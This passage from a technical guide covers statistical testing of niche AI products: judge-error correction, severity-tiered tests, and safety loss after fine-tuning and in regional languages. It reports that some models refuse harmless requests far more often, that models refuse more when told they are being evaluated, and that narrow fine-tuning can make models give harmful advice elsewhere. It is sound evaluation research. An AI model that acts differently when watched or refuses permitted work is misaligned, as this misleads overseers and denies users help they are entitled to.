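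| Dairies | Tests to show under one dangerous answer a year | Cost per dairy | Tests to show a risk of death under 1 in 1,000 per technician | Cost per dairy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,600 | $3,000 | 6,000 | $5,000 |
| 60 | 36,000 | $3,000 | 6,000 | $500 |
| 600 | 360,000 | $3,000 | 6,000 | $50 |
| 6,000 | 3,600,000 | $3,000 | 6,000 | $5 |

The choice of target therefore determines whether the cost of testing shrinks with the market. Under a total-harm target, the cost of grading test answers is part of v, the cost per user that grows with use, so a tiny market is no worse off than a large one. An individual-risk target makes grading part of F, the fixed cost, and the last few customers of a niche product pay heavily for the same protection. The costs of writing the assurance case and choosing the risks are part of F under either target.

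HSE's approach is the sensible one for the adviser. The developer should meet the limit on individual risk however small the market is, and use total harm to decide how much further to reduce the risk. The customs agent is different because its failures cost money and fall mostly on the freight firm that owns it. The firm can therefore decide how many false declarations a year it will accept. If it accepts ten, the agent must pass about 900 tests without a failure, compared with 9,000 if the firm accepts only one.

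### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the tests are drawn at random from the use profile, which is the range of inputs the system receives in real use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability depends on the environment as well as the product, and that the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose 2% of technicians' questions concern an old compressor that the developer has never heard of and the adviser always gets wrong. If the developer runs 300 tests that leave out this compressor and sees no failures, the formula would give a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is at least 2%.

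Questions that experts write to trip the system up are also not a random sample of the questions users ask, so the share the system fails is a poor estimate of its failure rate in use. They are better than random questions at finding faults, however, so a developer needs both kinds of test and should not add their results together.

The tests must also be independent. Language models make this easy to get wrong, because a developer can use one to turn 60 questions into 300 by rewording each five ways. If the reworded versions always pass or fail together, the developer effectively has 60 tests, and the upper bound is 5% rather than 1%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

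More testing may not help if the dependence between tests is unknown. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate. This is because unreliable software can also pass a very long run of tests if they are strongly correlated, and an assessor who cannot rule this out must allow for it. For a small developer, the practical answer is to collect questions from different dairies, technicians and machines, and to count each cluster of similar questions as roughly one test.

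The upper bound also depends on grading the answers correctly. If the grader notices only 80% of dangerous answers, 300 tests with none noticed put the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers at 1.25%. Accurate grading matters more as testing gets easier. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and observed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader now limited confidence instead.

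### Correcting for a model judge's mistakes

A model judge can grade thousands of answers, but it will miss some dangerous ones and flag some safe ones. Let t be the share of dangerous answers it flags, f the share of safe answers it flags, and r the share of all answers it flags. Then r = tp + f(1 − p), and solving for the failure rate gives

p = (r − f)/(t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect evaluators such as medical screening tests. To estimate t and f, the developer has an expert grade a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that the judge has also graded.

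Suppose the judge flags 120 of 3,000 answers from the adviser, or 4%. In the calibration set it flagged 45 of 50 dangerous answers (90%) and 4 of 200 safe ones (2%). The corrected failure rate is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 2.3%. This gives roughly 270 dangerous answers a year, compared with 480 at the raw rate.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the expert had found that the judge flags 3% of safe answers, the corrected rate would be 1.1%, and at 4% it would be zero. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose, which allows for errors in both sets of data, runs from zero to 4.4% in this example. Having the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would only lower the top of the interval to 4.2%. Having the expert grade 2,000 safe answers instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 3.5%.

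*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a pass-or-fail test on the same relationship. The threshold is the share of answers the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the target, minus a margin for uncertainty about the judge. With the numbers above and a target of 5%, the adviser passes if the judge flags fewer than about 4.6% of answers, so a flag rate of 4% passes. With a target of 1%, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. Because the judge flags 2% of safe answers, even a flawless adviser would almost certainly fail.

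For rare failures, a judge may therefore add little to what the expert could do alone. Feng and colleagues show that their method beats human grading only when the judge is good enough, and that uncertainty about the judge's error rates considerably reduces the statistical power of all the practical methods. In the example, the expert has already graded 250 answers for calibration. If the expert instead graded 300 answers drawn at random and found six dangerous ones, the interval would run from 0.7% to 4.3%, slightly better than the interval from the judge's grades of 3,000 answers.

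A judge is more useful as a filter. The expert could check all 120 flagged answers to remove the false alarms. If 61 prove dangerous and the judge catches 90% of dangerous answers, the failure rate is 61/(0.9 × 3,000), again about 2.3%. The interval is now roughly 1.7% to 2.9%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 90% catch rate. The 120 extra gradings cost only $600.

A judge's error rates, measured once, may no longer hold after the product changes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this condition can fail badly. Fiedler had two judges grade two models' answers to exam questions, and measured the judges' quality as t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology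 questions, one judge scored 0.38 with one model's answers but only 0.09 with the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it multiplies any error by about eleven. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the less accurate model came out ahead after correction, with high confidence.

A small developer should therefore recalibrate the judge after changing the underlying model, even if the test questions stay the same. Recalibration is another part of F that recurs with each new model.

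### What earlier evidence can add

Few niche developers can afford 36,000 expert-graded tests, but other evidence might replace some of them. The developer may have built similar products before, or may know that the general model did well elsewhere. An assessor can include such knowledge using Bayesian statistics, by stating a prior, meaning how probable each failure rate seems before testing, and then updating it with the test results.

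Littlewood and Strigini used this method in 1993 to show that an assessor who starts with almost no view of the failure rate, and then sees a system run for some period without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. For the adviser, 12,000 tests without a dangerous answer would leave a 50% chance of at least one in the first year. After 36,000 such tests, the chance would still be 25%.

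A strong prior changes the answer, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior rather than on the tests. In another of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and the software has run for a thousand hours without one. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the assessor must have believed before testing that the chance was close to even.

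Success with similar products is limited evidence that a new one will succeed. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor began with no view, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful advisers for other industries, there is still a one in seven chance that the sixth misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The evidence is weaker still for a fine-tuned model, because its weights have changed since the evidence was collected.

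Assessors can also find it hard to state a full prior honestly. Salako and Muhammad explain that conservative Bayesian methods require only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 70% probability that the failure rate is below some value. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the worst result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this approach for claims that a failure rate is below a given bound.

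Suppose the adviser's developer wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 12,000, and has some evidence that it is 1 in 120,000 or less. In the worst case, the rest of the probability is on failure rates just above the target, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

| Probability, before testing, that the rate is 1 in 120,000 or less | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
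| 50% | about 39,000 |
| 70% | about 28,000 |
| 90% | about 10,000 |

A 50% prior does not reduce the number of tests below the 36,000 required by the simple formula, partly because the Bayesian claim is stronger. It gives a 95% probability that the adviser meets the target, whereas the simple formula only ensures that an adviser that misses the target would rarely pass. A 90% prior would cut the number of tests by more than two-thirds, but a developer would need very good evidence to be 90% sure that a new product gives a dangerous answer less than once in ten years. A buyer who sees such a prior in an assurance case should ask where it came from.

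The assessor should also decide which claim to make before doing the calculation. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so a calculation that gives a conservative estimate of the failure rate may not give a conservative estimate of the chance of a year without failures.

### Testing by severity

Sorting failures by how much harm they can do usually saves more tests than using prior evidence does. Aviation regulators set failure targets this way, and the method suits a product that answers many harmless questions and a few dangerous ones. Suppose 5% of the questions put to the adviser involve opening pipework. Wrong answers to another 35% could spoil milk or damage a machine, and wrong answers to the rest could only waste time.

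| Kind of question | Questions a year | Failures allowed a year | Highest failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening pipework | 600 | 1 | 1 in 600 | 1,800 |
| Milk or machinery at risk | 4,200 | 42 | 1% | 300 |
| Only time at risk | 7,200 | 360 | 5% | 60 |
| Total | 12,000 | | | 2,160 |

The developer now needs 2,160 tests instead of 36,000, with the same limit of one dangerous answer a year. At $5 each, the cost falls from $180,000 to $10,800, or $180 per dairy. The evidence about pipework is no weaker, because only about 1,800 questions in a random sample of 36,000 would concern pipework. The other 34,200 could not produce the kind of failure the tests are meant to catch.

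This depends on sorting the questions correctly. A technician may ask why a gauge reads low and be told, without asking, that the pipe is safe to open. The developer should therefore also check the answers to supposedly harmless questions for dangerous advice, and move any kind of question that produces it into the top group. The 5% is also an estimate. If pipework actually accounts for 10% of questions, the top group needs 3,600 tests.

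A developer can also change the product so that the strictest target no longer depends on the model. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that let nobody assume safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. The adviser could likewise answer every pipework question with a page from an approved manual. The developer would still run the 1,800 pipework questions to check that the page appears, but a simple program could grade the answers, and the expert would need to read only the other 360.

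## Testing a model fine-tuned for a small industry

The company that trained the refrigeration adviser's base model (the general model before fine-tuning) has probably run thousands of safety and ability tests on it, at no cost to the 60 dairies. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so those results may not hold for the adviser.

### Which upstream evidence survives

Some upstream evidence does not depend on the weights. The dairy developer can run published test questions and grading software on the adviser as easily as on the base model. Records of the base model's training data are still accurate, though they leave out the dairy data. If the adviser stays on the upstream developer's servers, that company's filters for harmful inputs and outputs may still protect users, but the dairy developer should get this confirmed in writing.

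The base model's scores do not carry over to the fine-tuned model. Refusal rates, factual accuracy and general ability can all change after fine-tuning, sometimes for the better, and two models trained on the same data can change in opposite directions. The base model's scores are still useful for checking the developer's own test set-up. If the upstream developer reports that the base model refuses 98% of harmful requests, but the dairy developer measures 80% on the same unmodified model, something is probably wrong with the dairy developer's test run.

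### Why harmless training data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5 (most harmful). After training on one collection, Alpaca, the share of replies graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

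Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with that training. A later experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the training questions. Harmful replies increased far less than after training on answers written by people, so most of the damage seems to come from new content or a new format rather than from the training process itself.

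In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples and recorded which way its weights moved. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights drifted steadily in that same direction. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A developer who tests after a short trial run may see little damage, train for longer and lose most of the model's refusals.

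Careful choice of training data helps only a little. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random ones, but the tuned models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that the damage was greater when the new data resembled the original safety data. In one comparison, Llama-2-7B scored 44.7% on harmfulness when the two were similar and 39.7% when they were not. A small developer can seldom use this finding, because upstream developers rarely publish their safety data.

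### How far to trust a safety score

Tests of fine-tuned models are also less repeatable than tests of base models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets and saved 150 versions. It repeated each training run with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine things like the order of the training examples. It then gave each version 440 unsafe requests. Tuning on answers written by people made both models substantially more harmful, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, with the same data and settings, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

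A poor safety score can also mean that the model has stopped making sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. One dataset contained school science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, Qwen3-4B answered almost everything with a letter, including requests for help with crimes. The automatic grader marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the model's rate of harmful replies appeared to rise from 27% to 49%. When the same model was trained on worked maths problems instead, the rate fell to 8%.

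Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose training settings by accuracy on the task, as a real developer would, and to report accuracy and coherence alongside safety. Tested this way, fine-tuning looks less dangerous than it did in 2023. Harm usually rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, and both 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they began. Wang and colleagues saw the reverse, a late collapse, so a developer can't assume that longer training is either safer or riskier. The result also depends on the test. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its base model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

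Punctuation can cause a false alarm in a safety test. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". The search missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, so after training on legal text, Llama 3.2 1B seemed to comply with 70% of harmful requests when the true figure was 10%. The first version of the paper mistakenly reported a collapse in safety.

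### What tuning for an industry damages most

Paramkusham's study is the closest of these to the dairy adviser's situation, although it doesn't cover refrigeration. It adapted three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights to healthcare, law and finance, in 216 runs with three seeds. One, TinyLlama, refused nothing even before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the other two did not refuse by only 3.3 percentage points on average.

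Factual accuracy changed more for one of the models. Paramkusham measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. Gemma-2 2B lost 10% to 13% of its score after training on healthcare or finance. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell slightly after training on healthcare but rose after training on law or finance. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, so these results don't show that Gemma gave worse medical advice, but they do show that a model can keep refusing requests for bomb recipes while its factual accuracy falls.

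Han and Takahashi, whose count of safety notes on model cards appeared earlier, also compared some publicly shared adapted models with the general models they were built on, using 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. The table shows the average change in score, in points out of 100. A minus sign means the adapted model did worse.

| Base model (adaptations tested) | Safety | Cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
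|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

In three of the four groups, general ability fell the most, and safety did not collapse generally. The Qwen3 1.7B adaptations mainly became too cautious and refused many harmless requests. The sample is small and not random, and it includes models whose makers deliberately removed refusals. One of the eight models counted as Llama 1B adaptations is really the model before it was trained to follow instructions. Without it, safety falls by 3.1 points and general ability by 9.0. All three model judges agreed on only 22.4% of items, so differences of two or three points mean little.

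### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one subject can make it give harmful answers in others. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after they fine-tuned it only on insecure code, began to give harmful replies on unrelated subjects, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

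Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured it in eight open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, each trained on 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 items outside the training subject. If r is the rate of misbehaviour, their measure is

shift = (r after tuning − r before)/(1 − r before)

so a model that goes from 10% to 55% has used up half the room it had to get worse, and scores 0.5. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Size made no clear difference. An average can also hide a problem, since Gemma-4-31B's shift for deception alone was 0.43.

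For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. The shift was then close to zero, which is the most useful result for an honest developer. The intent that the data implies also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the effect largely disappears when the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model treats bad answers as a clue to what kind of author it is imitating. In the same paper's experiments, blocking a shared "persona" component inside the model throughout training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

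The dairy developer should therefore worry about wrong answers in its training data, such as old service notes that record a dangerous shortcut with ammonia. With the known defences, the model would mostly behave well on other subjects, but it would still learn the shortcut. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B misbehaved on 19.8% of general questions after training on subtly harmful medical advice. Mixing in a few well-chosen safe examples cut that to 1.5%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 52% of medical questions, the same as without the defence. This was consistent with the paper's aim of finding a defence that does not stop a model learning its task.

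### Whether the results reach current large models

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the largest open-weight model tested has 70 billion. The closed models were older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, not the strongest of 2026. Encouragingly, the two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested were also the least affected. But the study's training method may have changed only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design, so its near-zero result could be an accident.

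Closed models are harder to study because the vendor may add its own protection. GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, probably because OpenAI had built safeguards into its fine-tuning service. A current closed model might therefore lose less safety than these figures suggest, but the developer would have to test it to find out. Many small developers will tune small open models on their own computers, and the figures are roughly accurate for them.

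### Step 1: Try prompting and documents first

The dairy developer should first run the adviser's task test on the untuned base model, giving it good instructions and the approved manuals. Suppose the base model answers 70% of technicians' questions correctly alone and 88% with the manuals (all figures for the adviser here and below are invented). A fine-tuned model that answers 90% correctly is 20 points better than the base model alone but only two points better than the base model with the manuals, and fine-tuning makes the upstream test results much less useful.

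The usual mistake is to compare the tuned model, which has access to the product's documents, with a base model that doesn't. A buyer can spot this by asking how the base model performs with the same documents. Connecting documents to a model can also affect its safety, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues note from earlier research, so a product without fine-tuning still needs tests. Here we assume that the developer has a reason to fine-tune, because the base model keeps misreading the names technicians use for old parts.

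### Step 2: Freeze the base version

The developer saves the base model's weights, the standing instructions, the software version and the settings that control randomness. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the best substitute is a dated version that the vendor promises to keep.

If any of these conditions changes between tests, the comparison measures the effect of that change as well as the effect of fine-tuning. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies before any tuning was 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, depending on the standing instructions. The developer can detect such a change by testing the base model again at the end. If its score differs from the first by more than the normal variation between runs, something in the set-up has changed.

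### Step 3: Run the same tests on both models

Both models need a general refusal test, a general ability test and the adviser's own task test. Someone should also read a few dozen answers from each model, which would have exposed the single-letter answers and the curly apostrophes.

A general refusal test is a poor measure of the adviser's main danger, which is a confident wrong instruction. The 440 requests in the test above concern topics such as hate speech and crime, as well as unqualified medical, legal and financial advice. A technician with a leaking valve isn't asking for anything forbidden, and refusing to help could be dangerous. The developer needs questions from an experienced ammonia engineer. Some should leave out a fact the adviser ought to ask for, and some should contain a false assumption, such as that a pipe is empty because its gauge reads zero. For each answer, the engineer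 records whether following it would be dangerous and whether it expresses any doubt or sends the technician to the manual.

| Result | Base model with manuals | Tuned model with manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests (of 440) | 418 | 410 |
| Dangerous answers (of 600 on pipework) | 30 | 18 |
| Dangerous answers with no warning or doubt | 6 | 15 |
| Harmless pipework questions refused | 12 | 30 |

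Refusal test results have barely changed, and dangerous answers have fallen by 40%. But confident dangerous answers, which a technician is most likely to follow, have more than doubled. This is likely because the experts who wrote the training answers never sounded unsure.

Because both models answered the same questions, the developer can also count the changes one by one. Say the tuned model corrected b = 22 of the base model's dangerous answers and gave c = 10 new ones, out of n = 600. The improvement is (b − c)/n, or 2 percentage points, and its standard error is roughly

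√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

which is 0.94 points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the improvement could be very small. The engineer should read all ten new failures, because they show what the training has broken.

### Step 4: Repeat the training with several seeds

Suppose the developer trains five versions with different seeds, and they give 5, 8, 9, 11 and 17 dangerous answers to the same 300 pipework questions. The base model gives 15. A developer who trained only one version might have concluded that fine-tuning removes two-thirds of the dangerous answers, or that it makes the model slightly worse. If the range across seeds is wider than the improvement over the base model, the developer should doubt the training method before choosing a version.

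Training five versions of a small model is cheap, but grading their answers is expensive. At $5 an answer, an expert would charge $54,000 to grade all five versions on the full set of 2,160 questions from the plan that sorts tests by severity. Grading 300 answers from each version first costs $7,500, and then grading the chosen version on the full set adds $10,800. The full set must contain only new questions, because the version with five dangerous answers was probably lucky as well as good, and its score on the old questions will overstate its safety.

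### Step 5: Mix in safety data or apply a repair

The developer can try to restore lost safety by adding examples to the training data, limiting how the weights change, or editing the weights afterwards, but none of these methods works reliably.

| Repair | Reported benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add 250 safety examples to Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8% (Qi and colleagues) | 1,000 examples did no better, and the base model's rate was 5.5% |
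| Add preferred answers from a public safety dataset | None in the two models that had refused at first (Paramkusham) | Unrefused harmful requests rose by 9.6 points on average |
| Add 5% of safe examples, chosen because misbehaving models find them unlikely | Broad misbehaviour fell by 94% on average (Kaczér and colleagues) | Wrong answers in the trained subject were as common as before |
| Penalise the model for drifting from its base | Broad misbehaviour after training on bad legal advice fell from 25.3% to 2.2% (Kaczér and colleagues) | The model could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
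| SafeLoRA, which pushes stray weight changes back towards the original safety training | Llama 8B's harmful replies after maths training fell from 6.9% to 2.5% (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | Accuracy fell from 68% to 50% at the safest setting |
| A ready-made patch for each family of models | Safety rose by 8.5 points in Llama 1B adaptations (Han and Takahashi) | In 27B adaptations, safety rose by 5.6 points but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 |

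Paramkusham's result shows that a sensible repair can backfire. Most of the preferred answers in the safety dataset were helpful replies rather than refusals, so they taught the models to comply. The damage also varied widely by seed. In three runs on finance data that differed only in the seed, Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of harmful requests. A developer should read the safety examples before using them, and should suspect the repair if results vary more between seeds with it than without it.

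All these repairs address refusals or broad misbehaviour, neither of which is the adviser's worst fault. Its developer would probably do better to write training examples in which the right response to a pipework question is to ask for a missing fact, admit doubt or show a page of the manual, though none of these studies tested that approach.

### Step 6: Retest everything

A repair changes the weights again, so the developer has to repeat the accuracy tests as well as the safety tests. The SafeLoRA repair in the table clearly improved refusals but lowered accuracy by 18 points, which a test of refusals alone would have missed. Small details of a repair matter too. When Paramkusham first combined a safety add-on with the tuned models by a faulty method, unrefused harmful requests rose by 9.1 points, compared with 1.3 points under the correct method.

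If the adviser still gives too many dangerous answers confidently, the developer should stop tuning it and limit its answers about pipework to pages from the approved manual.

### Step 7: Write down what is inherited and what is new

The assurance case should identify where each piece of evidence came from, so that a buyer can see how much of it is about the product on sale.

| Claim about the adviser | Evidence | Origin |
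|---|---|---|
| Its base model learned from the data described | Upstream model card | Inherited, but says nothing about the dairy data |
| Its training answers are correct | An engineer's review of the dairy data | New |
| It refuses harmful requests | Published test, run again on the final weights | Inherited questions, new results |
| It still reasons and writes properly | Ability tests and a reading of sample answers | New |
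| It rarely gives confident dangerous instructions | Engineer's questions and grades | New |
| Outside filters block harmful content | Written confirmation from the vendor | Inherited, if the vendor gives it |

Developers usually go wrong here by copying the base model's safety score from its model card into the assurance case, where it looks like a result for the fine-tuned adviser. To prevent this, the developer can record a fingerprint of the tested weights next to every result. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the weights file. If it differs from the fingerprint of the adviser on sale, the score came from a different model.

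## Testing a system in a regional language

The health-information assistant runs on an unmodified general model, so the model developer's safety tests apply to part of it. But most of those tests were probably in English, and the assistant's 5,000 users write in a language with 200,000 speakers.

### Why safety training carries over unevenly

A model learns what to refuse and when to be careful mostly from English examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of how well this safety training carries over to other languages. Most of the studies attribute poor results to the first stage of training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. If little of that text was in a given language, later safety training does little for that language.

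Some safety training carries over between languages. One study in the review found that refusals have a similar internal structure across the languages in which a model has had safety training. The carryover seems weaker in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the model's internal representation of harm in English, even when the prompts use native context instead of a literal translation. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

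Models read text in fragments called tokens, and the same content takes many more tokens in South Asian scripts than in English. This makes each conversation more expensive and uses up length limits sooner. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, set a separate length limit for each language to allow for this. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, still hit the limit in 12% to 22% of its answers to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, but never in English. A health answer that is cut off may lose the warning at the end.

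English tests also leave out local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in Hausa, a West African language, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people. Translating an English list of harmful requests would not have exposed this, because the products are not on the list.

Few languages have their own safety benchmarks. The review found some for several languages of South and Southeast Asia and for Kazakh, but only a handful for African languages, and most developers of such benchmarks still start by translating English ones. The review covers only papers in English, so it may have missed local work. Even so, a developer working in a language with 200,000 speakers will probably find no ready-made benchmark.

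### How large the gap is

In 2023, researchers got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into low-resource languages. In high-resource languages the rate was below 15%. More recent results are milder. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 75 harmful requests in six languages. None of its English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The 9% is rough, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five translations and no native speaker checked the labels.

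Garg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights in English and five Indian languages. Averaging their results gives a refusal rate for harmful requests of 78% in English and 75% in the Indian languages, but there were large differences in both directions for individual models and languages. Qwen2.5-72B refused 76% in English and 60% in Tamil, while Gemma-3-27B refused 72% in English and 93% in Kannada.

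The models also refused 6.9% of harmless requests in the Indian languages, about four times the English rate of 1.6%. For a health assistant, such refusals may be the more common failure. A parent who is refused an answer about a child's fever may have nowhere else to ask.

The study mainly tested whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. Stating in the language of the prompt that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. The study doesn't show how often models recognise an unannounced test. But the health assistant's developer can easily avoid the problem by sending test questions through the ordinary user interface, with the usual standing instructions and no mention of a test.

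### What IndicSafe found

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared ten models across 12 South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, drawing on regional news, forums and social media. Of these, 330 concerned harms such as caste discrimination, religious hatred and false health claims, 125 were harmless and 45 were deliberately ambiguous. Native speakers translated the prompts for meaning rather than word for word. Bilingual reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28. If the unchecked translations have the same error rate, about 200 of them are faulty.

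Each model answered all 6,000 prompts, with a limit of 200 tokens per answer. GPT-4o then labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

| Model | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
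| Qwen1.5 7B | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| All ten models | 18.7% | 18.4% | 12.4% |

Some of these prompts are harmless, and refusing them is a mistake. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, Qwen1.5 7B refused 33.6% in Hindi and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. Mistral also had a high rate of unsafe answers, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is safe. None of the ten models is a leading one at the end of 2026, and the two worst are small.

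In the best-known result, all 12 translations of a prompt got the same label from the same model in only 12.8% of cases. A single odd label among the 12 counts as disagreement, so this doesn't mean that changing the language changes a model's behaviour 87% of the time. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). Models scored between 58% and 85% on a looser measure of consistency. On harmful prompts, most of the translations received a harmful label in 63.3% of cases.

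Grading errors also lower the 12.8% figure. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 answers and found that GPT-4o had labeled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were random, even a model that behaved identically in all 12 languages would score only about 22% (0.88¹²). The real effect is probably smaller, because grading errors tend to recur on the same difficult prompts.

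The labels cause some disagreement. The definition of "safe" includes appropriate refusals, so the same good answer could be labelled safe in Tamil and a refusal in Odia. Factual errors count as unsafe, so a model whose only fault is poor Odia looks dangerous. The 200-token limit may also have cut off more answers in some scripts than in others, and one of the paper's examples of an "ambiguous" answer, in Kannada, is unfinished.

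All 60,000 answers were to prompts in South Asian languages, so the 12.8% figure compares those languages with each other, not with English. It is still good evidence that a developer can't test in Hindi and assume the results hold in Odia. But it doesn't measure how often users come to harm, and a model that gave the same wrong dose in all 12 languages would get a perfect score.

### Three ways to build a test set

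The developer can machine-translate existing tests, have native speakers edit the translations, or have native speakers write new prompts. The times in the table are assumptions: five minutes to edit a prompt, and 15 minutes to write one and have a second speaker check it.

| Method | Speakers' time for 300 prompts | Cost at $30 an hour | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
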